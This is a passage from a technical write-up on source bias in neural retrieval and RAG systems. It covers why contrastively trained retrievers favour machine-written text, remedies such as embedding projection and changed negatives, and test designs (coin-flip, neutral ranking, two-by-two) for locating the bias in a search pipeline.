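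Training on relevance labels doesn't always make a retriever prefer machine text. All four retrievers learned to prefer human text when trained on the human-written NQ320K passages. Xion and Nejdl worry about a feedback loop, in which developers train retrievers on web text that is increasingly machine-written and the retrievers then promote more of it.

Some of this effect may come from retrievers learning the exact wording of passages that later appear in the test, since the training and test questions draw on the same collection. The NQ320K runs used 30,000 training pairs for 109,739 passages, which limits how many passages a retriever could have seen as positives but doesn't rule out this explanation. Xion and Nejdl describe the preference as brittle and unable to generalize, but they report each of these retrievers only on its own collection, so their results can't confirm that.

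### How labels could teach a style

Huang and colleagues argue that retrievers learn to favor machine text from features that it shares with passages labeled relevant.

They measured two such features. One is perplexity. The other is word specificity, based on inverse document frequency:

$$\text{IDF}(t)=\log\frac{N}{1+\text{df}(t)}$$

Here $N$ is the number of passages in the collection and $\text{df}(t)$ is the number that contain the word $t$. A word that occurs in one passage out of 100 has an IDF of about 4.6, and a word that occurs in one out of 10,000 has an IDF of about 9.2. Each passage's score is the median over its words. On MS MARCO, the differences in standard deviations are:

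| Comparison | Perplexity | Word specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Passages labeled relevant, compared with the rest | −0.214 | +0.047 |
| Machine rewrites, compared with human originals | −0.274 | +0.145 |

Labeled passages and machine rewrites are both more predictable than the texts they are compared with, and both use slightly rarer words. The difference in the first row probably arises because good answers tend to come from edited pages, while the rest of the collection is more mixed. The other *Cocktail* collections show the same perplexity gap wherever the comparison is possible.

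The differences are small, though. If both groups followed bell curves, a random labeled passage would be more predictable than a random unlabeled one about 56% of the time and have higher word specificity about 51% of the time.

A small difference can still enter the scores because of how contrastive training works. The loss is lowest when the scores match the true odds of each candidate being the positive. By Bayes' rule, those odds depend on how common such a passage is among positives compared with negatives. The ideal score is therefore

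$$s^*(q,d)=\log\frac{p_+(d\mid q)}{p_-(d\mid q)}+C(q),$$

where $p_+$ and $p_-$ are the distributions of positives and negatives, and $C(q)$ is the same for every candidate. Huang and colleagues then describe each passage by its content $m$ and its surface features $a$, such as fluency. The ratio splits into two parts:

$$s^*(q,d)=\underbrace{\log\frac{p_+(m\mid q)}{p_-(m\mid q)}}_{\text{content}}+\underbrace{\log\frac{p_+(a\mid q,m)}{p_-(a\mid q,m)}}_{\text{surface features}}+C(q)$$

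Suppose 60% of positives are smoothly written, compared with 50% of negatives with similar content. A smooth passage then gains log(0.6/0.5) = 0.18 points and a rough one loses log(0.5/0.4) = 0.22. This gap of 0.40 won't make a page about car ferries in Norway rank above one about the ferry to Sorn if their content scores are several points apart. But the two versions of the Sorn passage have nearly equal content scores, so 0.40 points could easily determine which ranks first. This would be the kind of shortcut that Dai and colleagues suspected when they published *Cocktail*.

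The derivation shows that a surface feature can enter the score, but not how much it does in a real retriever, which has limited capacity and data. The table also does not directly measure the second term, which compares positives and negatives with the same content. It compares all labeled passages with everything else, so labeled passages could be more predictable only because they cover different subjects. In that case, the second term might be zero.

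The two measured features are also too weak to explain the preference on their own. Word specificity correlates with the scores of the five fine-tuned retrievers at only 0.003 to 0.012, even more weakly than perplexity does. Huang and colleagues present the two features as examples and acknowledge that retrievers may pick up many others that are hard to list.

### A shared direction in the embeddings

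One can look for the combined effect of these features without naming them. For each matched pair, Huang and colleagues subtracted the human version's embedding from the machine version's, then averaged the differences:

$$\bar\delta_{\text{LH}}=\text{average of }\big[E_P(d^G)-E_P(d^H)\big]$$

Rewriting tends to move a passage's embedding in this direction. They computed a second direction from MS MARCO by subtracting a negative's embedding from the embedding of the labeled positive for the same query. To keep the topics similar, they drew each negative at random from BM25's top ten results.

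If relevance training and machine rewriting are unrelated, the two directions should be nearly perpendicular. In 768 dimensions, two random directions have a cosine similarity beyond ±0.11 less than 0.3% of the time. The measured similarity is above 0.11 for most collections and across the retrievers tested, but near or below it for a few collections.

Real embeddings don't spread out evenly like random vectors, so this baseline is too easy to beat. Huang and colleagues therefore added a check on DRAGON's embeddings. In each of 1,000 trials, they reversed the human-to-machine direction in randomly chosen pairs and recomputed the similarity. None of the trials reached the original value. The same check confirmed that rewriting moves embeddings in a consistent direction, both within a collection and across collections.

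The shared direction accounts for only a small part of how rewriting shifts any one passage. In the FEVER collection, the shift from a passage to its rewrite has an average cosine of 0.15 with the collection's overall direction, so only about 2% of the shift's squared length lies along that direction. For one FEVER passage, titled "Infinity Watch", the cosine is −0.22, so rewriting shifted it against that direction.

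DRAGON had already been through relevance training, so its embeddings can't show whether training created the overlap. Measuring the two directions in Contriever or SimCSE before and after fine-tuning would be more informative, because the overlap should grow if the mechanism is right.

### Changing the negatives

Under the formula for the ideal score, surface features matter only if positives and negatives differ in them. This prediction is easier to test. If every negative is itself a labeled answer to some other query, about 60% of the negatives in the example above will also be smooth, and the bonus becomes log(0.6/0.6) = 0.

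Huang and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on MS MARCO three times, changing only the negatives. The first run used the positives of other queries in the same batch as negatives. The standard run added one "hard" negative per query, a passage that a search of the collection had ranked highly but nobody had labeled relevant. The last run used only the hard negative.

| Negatives | Mean ΔNDSR@5 | Datasets leaning to machine text | Mean NDCG@5 |
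|---|---|---|---|
| Batch only | −0.023 | 7 of 14 | 0.475 |
| Batch and hard negative | −0.097 | 13 of 14 | 0.493 |
| Hard negative only | −0.109 | 14 of 14 | 0.487 |

This is probably the best evidence for the mechanism. The model, queries and labeled positives were the same in all three runs, but the preference was about four times as strong when the negatives came from the wider collection. The retriever showed no consistent preference when trained with batch negatives alone.

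Nearly all of the change comes from adding any hard negatives. The last two rows differ little, and across three random seeds their average absolute preferences differ by only 0.001 to 0.006. The results therefore support a difference between training with and without hard negatives better than they support a steady increase with the mismatch.

Leaving out hard negatives lowers average accuracy from 0.493 to 0.475. Almost all of that loss is on DL19, DL20, TREC-COVID and Touché-2020. On the other ten datasets, the average falls only from 0.447 to 0.445. The four datasets have only about 50 queries each, so the size of the loss is uncertain. But they also have many relevant documents per query, so the loss could matter to operators whose searches do too.

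Hard negatives are also harder than batch negatives to tell apart from the positive. To check whether this caused the preference, Huang and colleagues used BM25 to pick each hard negative from passages labeled relevant to other queries. These negatives were on related subjects but came from the same pool as the positives. The mean preference was again −0.023.

That result suggests the cause is the pool of negatives rather than their difficulty. It isn't conclusive, because the labeled passages are a small part of MS MARCO's 8.8 million, so the closest match among them will often be less close than the closest in the full collection. Accuracy was only 0.478, which suggests these negatives were less useful for training than ordinary hard ones. Huang and colleagues warn that changing the negatives can also change their difficulty, their topics and how many are actually relevant. They call relevance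 supervision "a plausible contributor to source bias, rather than its sole cause", although elsewhere they call it a key driver.

The choice of negatives may also explain why the two studies disagree. Xion and Nejdl found that training on human NQ320K passages produced a strong preference for human text. But Huang and colleagues tested a DPR model trained only on Natural Questions, and it favored machine text on every dataset, including Natural Questions itself (−0.106). DPR's best recipe adds a BM25 hard negative to the in-batch negatives, while Xion and Nejdl describe a standard contrastive loss and mention no hard negatives. If they used none, their retrievers had little chance to learn that labeled passages are smoother than the rest, and familiarity with the human wording could have had the larger effect. Researchers could test this by training on NQ320K with and without hard negatives,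 then evaluating on a different collection.

### Retrievers that prefer certain documents for any query

Research that doesn't involve machine-written text also supports this explanation. In *Do Neural Retrievers Prefer Certain Documents?*, Valentini, Altszyler and Fajcik (2026) studied what they call a relevance prior, the probability that annotators would label a document relevant, judged from the document alone.

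They first created such a prior deliberately. Their training set had 1,000 questions with relevant answers from online forums and about 200,000 unlabeled documents of similar topic and length. They added the string "[X]" to the start of 90% of the relevant documents and 10% of the others, then fine-tuned two small retrievers. In the test set, half of the relevant documents had the marker, so it didn't help identify them. The retrievers still ranked relevant documents lower when the marker was missing. This didn't happen when the marker had been equally common in both groups during training, or with BM25.

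The experiment shows that contrastive training can turn a meaningless feature into a ranking advantage. But a marker on 90% of positives and 10% of negatives is a far more reliable clue than fluency. It is worth 4.4 points in the ideal score, about 11 times as much as the smooth writing in the earlier example.

Valentini and colleagues then looked for natural priors in three recent embedding models built on large language models: bge-en-icl, NV-Embed-v2 and gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct. They trained a simple classifier on bge-en-icl's document embeddings to separate relevant documents from negatives, without showing it any queries. On documents it hadn't seen, the classifier did well for FEVER, Climate-FEVER, Natural Questions and MIRACL (a collection of Wikipedia paragraphs), but barely better than chance for SciFact and NFCorpus. Classifiers trained on the three models' embeddings gave the same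 documents moderately correlated scores (0.49 to 0.69).

Relevant documents with a high prior also tended to rank higher for their own queries. Differences in length or easier queries could explain this, so Valentini and colleagues matched high-prior and low-prior Wikipedia paragraphs on features such as length and had a language model write queries for both. All three embedding models still found the high-prior paragraphs more easily, and BM25 showed a much smaller gap.

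They asked a language model to compare examples and describe what sets high-prior documents apart, then checked whether a second model could use the description to sort new documents. In MS MARCO, high-prior passages were clean, objective and educational, while low-prior ones were badly formatted, disjointed or commercial. Using this description, the second model sorted 69% of new passages correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. In forum answers, theoretical explanations had a higher prior than step-by-step instructions, and sorting on that basis was 74% accurate.

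Some of these differences come from how people built the datasets. MIRACL's annotators wrote questions from the first 100 words of Wikipedia articles, so the labeled passages are mostly introductions. FEVER's claims come from popular articles, so its labeled passages cover well-known subjects.

Such a prior can favor one version of a matched pair for its clean, self-contained prose, but any advantage for popular topics cancels out because both versions cover the same subject. Edits such as removing the footnote marks from the *Chicago Fire* passage could move a rewrite toward the style that annotators' choices favor.

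Valentini and colleagues suggest that the preference for machine text may partly be a relevance prior, but they didn't test it. A simple test would be to run their classifier on both versions of each matched pair and check whether the machine version gets the higher prior, and whether the retriever favors the machine version most strongly in the pairs with the largest gap in priors.

The planted marker shows that a prior can lower a document's rank, but the paper claims only an association for real retrievers. The models were also trained on tasks other than retrieval, so the prior may not come from relevance labels alone. Still, on most datasets, relevant documents were easier to separate in bge-en-icl after fine-tuning than in the language model it started from.

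### Remedies

An operator who trains a retriever can choose negatives that resemble the positives, though this may reduce accuracy. Other remedies change the stored embeddings, the training loss or the generator.

**Removing the direction.** Huang and colleagues took the average human-to-machine direction, scaled it to length 1 and called it $n$. They then removed the part of each passage embedding $v$ that lies along it:

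$$v'=v-(v^{\top}n)\,n$$

This takes one pass over the stored embeddings and no retraining. They estimated the direction from 1,100 matched pairs in other collections to avoid fitting it to the test data. On five datasets, the mean preference fell to 10% of its original value for ANCE, 48% for RetroMAE, 52% for coCondenser, 65% for TAS-B and 67% for DRAGON.

Across all 14 datasets, the preference shrank in 68 of 70 cases. ANCE's mean preference fell to 13% of its original value, but this overstates the improvement, because some datasets ended up favoring human text and canceled out others in the mean. The average size of its preference, ignoring direction, fell only to 39% of its original value. On SciFact, ANCE's preference went from −0.025 to +0.095. Repeating the procedure with Qwen3-32B's rewrites reduced the preference in 23 of 25 cases.

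Huang and colleagues count this as support for their mechanism, but the projection, like the perplexity correction, would work no matter what caused the preference. Its success on other collections shows that the direction is similar across them, but not that relevance labels created it.

The larger practical concern is accuracy, which Huang and colleagues don't report for the projected embeddings. They say the direction overlaps with the one that separates relevant passages from irrelevant ones, so removing it could also remove some useful information. An operator should therefore measure NDCG before and after.

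**Penalizing the preference during training.** In their original paper, Dai and colleagues add a term to the training loss that penalizes biased examples. It works with different neural retrievers, and a setting controls its strength. A simple penalty of this kind would be

$$L=L_{\text{rank}}+\lambda\,\max\big(0,\;s(q,d^G)-s(q,d^H)\big),$$

which adds nothing when the human version scores at least as high and grows with the machine version's lead. A larger $\lambda$ makes the retriever give more weight to closing that gap and less to ordinary ranking. Dai and colleagues report that their constraint reduces source bias to different degrees, depending on its strength. The approach requires machine rewrites of training passages, and a retriever trained on one generator's rewrites may still favor another's.

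**Changing the generator.** *Mitigating Source Bias with LLM Alignment*, a 2025 paper from some of the same researchers, leaves the retriever alone and trains the language model to write text that retrievers don't favor. The code release, which KID-22 published as *LLM-SBM*, builds pairs of preferred and rejected outputs automatically. It then applies direct preference optimization, a method that makes a model more likely to produce the preferred output of each pair. The loss for each pair is

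$$L=\delta^{\alpha}\,L_{\text{DPO}},$$

where $\delta$ measures how large the preference difference is and $\alpha$ controls how much that matters. With a positive $\alpha$, pairs with a large difference count for more. Training Llama 3 8B this way takes about four hours and 40 minutes on one graphics card, and KID-22 describes the model's general abilities as intact.

A search operator can't apply this remedy to pages that other people generate. Companies that offer language models could, but someone who generates pages to attract search traffic benefits from the bias, so they have good reason to use a model without the extra training.

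## Separating the retriever's effect from the answering model's

Suppose someone notices that 60% of the pages an AI assistant cites are machine-written. The index may simply hold a lot of such pages, the retriever or the reranker may favor them, or the answering model may pick them out of an even mix. An operator who can read the system's logs and rerun parts of it can tell these apart. (Anyone who sees only the citations has to test the product from the outside, with much less to go on.)

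### Logging the source mix at each stage

For every query in a test set, the operator saves the first-stage candidates, the reranked list that reaches the answering model, and the documents that the answer cites. Labeling each document as human-written or machine-written then gives the machine-written share at each stage. In a live index some labels would be guesses, so it is safer to count only pages of known origin and report how many were excluded. The baseline should be the machine-written share of pages on the subjects users ask about, because generated pages may be concentrated on a few topics.

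An invented log might look like this:

| Stage | Machine share | Log-odds | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index | 30% | −0.85 | |
| First-stage candidates | 42% | −0.32 | +0.52 |
| Reranked list | 55% | +0.20 | +0.52 |
| Citations | 60% | +0.41 | +0.20 |

The log-odds of a share $p$ are $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. They suit this job because each stage is a filter. If a stage keeps a fraction $r_G$ of the machine-written pages it receives and a fraction $r_H$ of the human-written ones, then

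$$\text{log-odds after}-\text{log-odds before}=\ln\frac{r_G}{r_H}.$$

A change of 0.52 means the retriever kept machine-written pages 1.69 times as often as human-written ones. The reranker did the same, and the answering model cited machine-written pages 1.23 times as often. Percentage points would be misleading here because the same ratio of 1.69 raises a machine-written share of 30% to 42%, but a share of 90% to only 94%.

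The log-odds rise by 1.25 in total. The retriever and the reranker each account for about 42% of that increase, and the answering model accounts for 16%, so an operator with this log would look at the ranking first.

Counting citation markers and counting cited documents can give different shares, so an operator should pick one in advance. In *CITECHOICE*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) collected answers from a search agent built on GPT-5.4, and a typical answer had 29 markers pointing to only six documents. A few citations may also point to pages that no search returned. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that these made up from less than 1% to 5% of cited addresses, depending on the platform. An operator should log them separately, since the retriever didn't supply them.

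### A log from a real experiment

Yu and colleagues published the figures for such a log from their experiment with added GPT-5-nano pages. Either BM25 or GPT-5-nano chose the top ten, and GPT-5-nano wrote the answers. Converting their shares to log-odds gives:

| Ranker | Machine share of pool | Of top ten | Of citations | Change at ranking | Change at answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 33% | 43% | 56% | +0.41 | +0.53 |
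| BM25 | 50% | 68% | 77% | +0.76 | +0.44 |
| BM25 | 67% | 81% | 87% | +0.75 | +0.45 |
| GPT-5-nano | 33% | 45% | 53% | +0.50 | +0.30 |
| GPT-5-nano | 50% | 76% | 79% | +1.15 | +0.14 |
| GPT-5-nano | 67% | 80% | 82% | +0.69 | +0.11 |

Both stages favor machine-written text in every row. In the first row, the answering model seems to have a larger effect than BM25, but this is partly because the small pool held only five machine-written pages per query. Those pages could fill at most half of the top ten, and BM25 ranked 4.3 of the five there on average.

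The same answering model also shifts the mix much less when GPT-5-nano does the ranking, plausibly because the ranker has already removed most of the human-written pages that the answering model would have passed over. The shift logged at each stage therefore depends on which pages the previous stage let through, so an operator can't assume that an answering model will cause the same shift in one system as in another.

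An answering model can also cite machine text less often than the retriever returns it. In the experiment with deliberately false pages, machine text made up as much as 24% of BM25's top ten results but never received more than 0.5% of the citations.

A log like this can locate a shift but can't establish that it is a bias, because the machine-written and human-written pages in a natural index differ in content as well as authorship. A retriever that keeps machine-written pages 1.69 times as often may be working correctly if those pages answer the question better. In the main experiment by Yu and colleagues, for example, the generated pages were correct more often than the real ones. Generated pages can also fit the question unusually well. *LLMs are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Retrieval Augmented Generation* included a small test on 100 passages, using text that a model had written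 directly from a question and its answer. GPT-3.5 preferred these passages 86% of the time on Natural Questions and 75% on MS MARCO, though Llama 2 did so only 38% and 57% of the time.

### Building an index for the two interventions

Matched pairs remove differences in relevance, but the usual mixed corpus holds both versions of every page, so near-duplicates crowd the context that the answering model reads. If the system passes ten documents to the model and these are always both versions of five pages, exactly half are AI-generated, however strongly the retriever favors one version. The model also gets five pages' worth of information instead of the usual ten.

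It is better to index one randomly chosen version of each page and keep the other on file. Giving the machine version a 30% chance of being chosen would imitate the invented system above. Because the choice is random, the machine-written pages are as relevant as the human-written ones, apart from chance differences.

This index is closer to a real search than a paired test is, because a machine-written page competes with pages that say other things, never with the human-written version of the same text. A small advantage in score will therefore change the answering model's context less than a win rate on pairs might suggest, and a retriever with a clear preference on pairs could still have little effect on citations.

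### Testing the answering model with a coin flip

To test the answering model, the tester freezes the list of pages retrieved for a query, then flips a coin for each page to choose whether the model reads the human-written or AI-generated version. The page's position, title, address and date stay the same. The model then writes an answer and cites its sources as usual.

In the deployed system, machine-written pages may sit near the top because the retriever ranked them there. Choosing the human or machine version of each page by coin flip breaks this link between source and rank. Every slot is then equally likely to hold either version, so if source doesn't affect which pages the answering model cites, half its citations should go to machine text. Running each list again with every flip reversed removes more noise, because each page then appears in both versions in the same slot.

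Suppose 300 queries with five slots each, run both ways, produce 1,200 citations, of which 660 go to machine versions. The machine share is 55% and the odds are 660 to 540, or 1.22, almost the same as the 1.23 in the invented log. A preference for machine wording would be enough to explain the answering model's step. If the share were 50%, the step would have to come from something else, such as relevance or the order of the list.

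Selvam and Ghosh used a similar procedure to study formatting. They replayed saved search sessions, changed one page or the order of two pages, and checked by computer that nothing else differed. The changed page was a machine rewrite, either in plain prose or with headings and lists, while the other pages stayed as the agent had found them. The structured version received 0.50 more citations per answer (95% interval 0.20 to 0.84), but it was not clearly more likely to be cited at least once. Vishwakarma, Kumar and Jamidar (2026), in *What Gets Cited*, found that formatting had little effect on which of two sources a model cites first. So if a generator tends to add headings and bullet points, a coin-flip test that counts citation markers may pick up the effect of formatting. Removing the formatting from both versions avoids this.

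The page's address should stay the same because models respond to it. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, the pages that agents cited came from more popular domains than the search results as a whole. If most machine-written pages in a live index come from obscure sites, this tendency would lower those pages' share of the citations and could hide a preference for their wording.

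Repeated runs are also necessary. When Selvam and Ghosh regenerated answers from identical sessions, 15% of the decisions to cite or not cite a page changed. They estimated that this randomness accounted for 45% of the variance in effects measured from a single answer per condition. Averaging several answers per list is an easy way to reduce that variance.

### Testing the retriever with tied scores

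To test the retriever, the tester keeps the answering model fixed and replaces the ranking with a neutral one. The neutral ranking gives both versions of a page the same score, such as the average of the real retriever's two scores, so a page's rank depends on its content and not on which version is in the index. If the corpus holds both versions, they tie, and a random draw decides which comes first. If it holds only one version of each page, no such draw is needed, because one already chose the version when the index was built.

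If the retriever has no source bias, this swap should barely change the machine share of the citations. If the share drops, the retriever's preference was affecting the citations the user sees. The tester can do the same with the reranker's scores, alone or together with the retriever's. A frozen-pool test will show whether the reranker has a preference. A debiased retriever could also supply the neutral ranking, but it would be less exact because the published debiasing methods reduce source bias without eliminating it.

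*Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In-or Learned from Data?* (2026) uses this kind of swap to study a different bias, toward answers at certain places in a passage. It kept the answering model, prompt, corpus and order of the context fixed and changed only the retriever, comparing four versions trained on answers at different places. The model's answers were most accurate when the information was in the part of the passage that the retriever's training had favored. A retriever trained on balanced data reduced the paper's index of this unevenness from 0.448 to 0.104 when the model was given one passage, and from 0.335 to 0.055 when it was given five. Giving the model more passages reduced the effect of the retriever's bias but didn't remove it.

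### Combining them in a two-by-two design

Running all four combinations on the same queries shows whether the effects of the retriever and the answering model depend on each other, which intervening on each one alone cannot show.

This requires a neutral answering model as well as the neutral ranking. The coin flip can provide one by choosing which version of each page the model reads, while the tester credits each citation to the version that was in the index. The model's choice of citations then cannot depend on whether the indexed version was human-written or AI-generated, although the model still cites relevant pages and favors some positions over others.

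Suppose the machine shares of the citations are:

| | Answering model as deployed | Answering model neutral |
|---|---|---|
| **Ranking as deployed** | 60% | 54% |
| **Ranking neutral** | 36% | 32% |

Making the ranking neutral lowers the share by 24 points (60 to 36) with the deployed answering model and by 22 points (54 to 32) with the neutral one, an average of 23. Making the answering model neutral lowers the share by 6 points (60 to 54) with the deployed ranking and by 4 points (36 to 32) with the neutral one, an average of 5.

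These averages add up to 28 points, the whole difference between 60% and 32%. With both components neutral, machine versions receive 32% of citations, close to their 30% share of the index. The remaining 2 points come from which relevant pages happened to enter the index as machine versions. An operator who wanted to change the citations would start with the ranking, because changing only the answering model would leave the share at 54%.

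The interaction is the difference between the two ranking effects, 24 − 22 = 2 points. The answering model's preference adds slightly more when the ranking is biased too, but the difference is too small to matter in practice.

A large interaction between the ranking and the answering model would matter because fixing either one could solve most of the problem. Suppose the share were 60% as deployed, 38% with only the ranking neutral, 36% with only the answering model neutral, and 34% with both neutral. Making the ranking neutral would then lower the share by 22 points with the deployed answering model but by only 2 points with the neutral one. Most of each component's effect would occur only when the other was not neutral.

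The interaction is harder to measure than the average effects. If each of the four shares has an independent standard error of 2 points, each average effect has a standard error of 2 points, but the interaction has one of 4. The answering model's 5-point effect would then be distinguishable from zero, but the 2-point interaction would not. Using the same queries in all four runs usually reduces these errors, and resampling whole queries gives the right interval either way.

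No published study appears to have run this design for source bias. The nearest relative concerns gender and political bias. Kim, Springer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Bias in RAG*, connected 20 differently biased embedding models for each kind of bias to six language models and found that the whole system's bias followed a straight line:

$$R=s\,E+L+\epsilon$$

Here $R$ is the bias of the system, $E$ is the bias of the embedding model, and $L$ is the bias of the language model when it answers without documents. The slope $s$ is the language model's sensitivity to the retrieved documents, and $\epsilon$ covers everything else. This sensitivity differed between models and was higher for gender bias than for political bias.

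Measuring the components separately was not enough to predict the combined system's score, so a tester has to run them together. On a scale from −1 (fully liberal) to +1 (fully conservative), Llama 3.1 8B scored −0.85 on its own and the embedding model scored −0.43, but together they scored −0.50. Kim and colleagues passed only one document to the language model, so the slopes could differ in a system that passes ten.

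### Position in the list

Answering models often favor pages near the top of the list, which can make a retriever's bias look like the answering model's. Suppose the context holds machine-written pages at ranks 1 and 2 and human-written pages at ranks 3 to 5, and the model cites only the first two because of their position. The machine-written share rises from 40% to 100% at the answering stage, even though authorship didn't affect the model's choice. A coin-flip test would give 50%. The two-by-two design counts this rise as part of the ranking's effect, because the neutral answering model still favors early positions. Shuffling the list before the model reads it shows how much of the ranking's effect depends on order.

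How much position matters is less clear. In the sessions of Selvam and Ghosh, the agent cited 85.1% of the pages that first appeared at rank 1 and 42.8% of those at rank 5. But search engines put better pages first. When Selvam and Ghosh swapped two pages that supported the same fact, moving a page up raised its chance of a citation by only 7.9 points in the main experiment and by nothing in a second one. (A swap does not always move a page from rank 5 to rank 1, so the gap of 42.3 points is not directly comparable.)

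Vishwakarma and colleagues got a far stronger result with two sources that differed only in their order. For all six language models, the odds that the first citation went to the source listed first were about 1,800 to 1 or higher. When two sources say the same thing and most answers cite only one, almost nothing but order can affect which one is cited. This is another reason not to put both versions of a page in the same context.

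Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025), in *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, found that passage order hardly affects whether answers are correct. With five passages from a real retriever and reranker, Qwen 2.5 7B answered 68.5% of questions correctly in rank order and 71.0% in random order, not a significant difference. Order could still affect citations, because a model can get the same correct answer from either of two pages and cite only the one it read first. *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) adds that the influence of each position varies between models and shrinks as the list gets longer. A tester should therefore measure position effects on the deployed model, with the usual number of documents.

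### Queries that a model writes

Many assistants rewrite the user's question before searching. If the answering model also writes the queries, replacing it changes the retrieval too, and in the two-by-two design the effect of the changed ranking will look like an effect of the answering model. Saving the queries and reusing them in all four runs prevents this.

Query wording should be tested separately, because the lexical retrievers that Huang and colleagues studied all shifted toward machine text when GPT-4 rephrased the queries. An operator can run the search once with users' own words and once with the model's. If the share of machine text among the candidates rises only with the model's wording, the cause is the model that wrote the queries, even though the shift appears at the retrieval stage of the log.

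It is hard to predict how rewriting the query will affect a dense retriever's biases. Goyal and colleagues tested this for biases such as those toward short texts and early answers. They did not compare human and machine text, but a machine rewrite of a document can differ from the original in any of these ways. One technique, HyDE, has a language model write an imaginary answer and searches with that instead of the question. It nearly doubled the average bias of one retriever, CoCo-DR. Another technique, which adds an imaginary answer to the question, more than halved the average bias of DRAGON.

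Simple rewriting seemed to work best, cutting the average t-statistic from 8.72 to 4.02, but Goyal and colleagues concluded that noise explained much of the apparent improvement. They found that simple rewriting had made scores depend more on position and repetition. A t-statistic is an average gap divided by its standard error, so it also falls when scores become noisier. With 200 pairs and an average gap of 0.02, it is 9.4 if the gaps have a standard deviation of 0.03 and 4.0 if they have one of 0.07. A tester who compares source bias before and after rewriting should report the size of the gap as well as its significance.

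### Agents that search more than once

An agent reads some results, writes a new query and searches again, so a coin flip that changes a page in the first batch may also change the agent's next query and the later results. Freezing the whole session and regenerating only the final answer, as Selvam and Ghosh did, isolates the effect on the choice of citations. Letting the agent redo its search measures the total effect, including any effect through new queries. The difference between the two results shows how much the agent's searching contributes.

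Agents also discard much of what they find. *ScholarCatalyst* (2026), a benchmark for finding papers that inspired later research, reports that about half of the target papers never appeared in an agent's searches. Among the targets in the retriever's top 100, two kinds of agent kept only 57% and 48% near the top of their final lists. In one case, the retriever ranked two target papers first and fifth, and one of the agents found both in its first search but kept neither. The benchmark tests relevance, not authorship, but an agent that drops this many good documents could substantially change the proportion that are AI-generated. The log should therefore record every search and count repeated pages only once.

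### Evidence on answering models' own preferences

The best-known early result comes from *Blinded by Generated Contexts* (2024), which gave language models two passages that led to different answers. A retriever had found one in Wikipedia, and a language model had written the other from the question alone. GPT-4 answered 91% of the Natural Questions items correctly when only the generated passage was right, but 18% when only the Wikipedia passage was right.

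The generated and retrieved passages differed in more than authorship. The generated ones resembled the question more closely and were complete texts, while the retrieved Wikipedia passages were about 100 words cut from longer articles. On a scale from −1 (preference for retrieved text) to +1 (preference for generated text), Llama 2 13B's score on Natural Questions fell from 0.61 to 0.22 when the generated passages were cut off in the same way. Much of the effect therefore came from how the passages were made, and the experiment can't isolate the effect of authorship.

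The preference is much smaller with paraphrased passages. In *LLMs are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, models answered questions from two passages and reported which one they had used. GPT-3.5 chose its own rewrite over the human passage 57% of the time on Natural Questions and 59% on MS MARCO. Llama 2 chose its own 52% and 41% of the time. With 1,000 questions per collection, GPT-3.5's figures are unlikely to be due to chance, so the title's "not biased" is a little too strong. But GPT-3.5 chose the passage listed first 72% and 74% of the time, so order mattered more than authorship. A model's report of which passage it used may also be wrong.

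Abolghasemi, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, tested the effect of telling the answering model who wrote each document. Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B and GPT-4 each answered 500 questions from Natural Questions and 500 from MS MARCO, using lists in which one document held the answer. Llama 3 had rewritten either that document or all the others. The models were given each list with no labels, with true labels ("written by Human" or "written by LLM"), and with the labels swapped. The full tables are in Abolghasemi's doctoral thesis, *Evaluation of bias and robustness in search and conversational systems* (2026).

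All three models favored documents labeled as human-written. When the relevant document in Natural Questions was human-written, 59.9% of Llama 3's citations were correct with true labels and 44.8% with swapped labels. For GPT-4 the figures were 66.1% and 60.3%. Across all models and both collections, a human label on the relevant document raised the percentage of correct citations by 5.4 to 15.6 points. The effect remained when people had written every document, or when Llama 3 had rewritten every one, so the labels caused it, not the text. However, the prompt included a notice that some documents were machine-generated, which may have led the models to give weight to the labels.

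The runs without labels are more informative about source bias. On Natural Questions, Mistral cited the relevant document for 78.4% of questions when it was human-written and 76.6% when it was machine-written. Llama 3's figures were 71.0% and 69.2%, and GPT-4's was 68.8% in both cases. These differences are well within chance, so they give no sign of a preference for machine text. However, the test is not very sensitive, because the other documents did not contain the answer, and a mild preference would show up mainly when two documents answer the question.

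These results suggest that answering models have at most a modest preference for machine-written paraphrases, and that labels, order and fit to the question can all matter more. If an assistant's context includes bylines or notices that a page is AI-generated, the answering model may even shift the balance back toward human text. A coin-flip test should leave such labels out or vary them separately. The models in all three studies are several generations old, so current models may behave differently.

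### Reading the results together

The table assumes that the tester has a log from the live index and has run both interventions on matched pages.

| Log from the live index | Coin-flip test: machine share of citations | Neutral ranking on matched pages | Most likely responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| High machine share at every stage, with little change | About 50% | Little change | The index |
| Share rises before the answering model | About 50% | Share of citations falls | The retriever or reranker |
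| Share rises before the answering model | About 50% | Little change | Relevance: the live machine-written pages fit the queries better |
| Share rises before the answering model, but only with model-written queries | About 50% | Share falls, but only with model-written queries | The query writer, together with the retriever |
| Share rises between context and citations | Clearly above 50% | Little change | The answering model |
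| Share rises between context and citations | About 50% | Share of citations falls | The ranking, passed on by a preference for early positions |
| Share rises between context and citations | About 50% | Little change | Relevance, or cues such as the site's address |
| Share rises at both points | Clearly above 50% | Share falls, but stays above the index's | Both; the two-by-two design gives their sizes |
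| Many cited pages appear in no search result | Not informative | Not informative | The answering model's memory |

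## Testing a search product from the outside

Anyone can type queries into ChatGPT, Copilot or Bing and save the results and citations. But an outside tester can't see the ranking scores or swap a page for a rewrite of it, and doesn't know how much of the index is machine-written. Without matched pairs, the machine-written pages may also differ in relevance from the human-written ones. The tester even has to guess which pages are machine-written, usually with a detector, a program that predicts from the text whether a language model wrote it. An outside audit can therefore measure how much machine-written text users see, but it can't establish on its own that the ranking favors such text.

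### Correcting for detector errors

A detector catches only some machine-written pages (its true positive rate, TPR) and wrongly flags some human-written ones (its false positive rate, FPR). The share of pages it flags combines the two:

$$\text{observed}=\text{true}\times\text{TPR}+(1-\text{true})\times\text{FPR}$$

Solving for the true share gives the Rogan-Gladen correction, which dates from 1978:

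$$\text{true share}=\frac{\text{observed share}-\text{FPR}}{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}}$$

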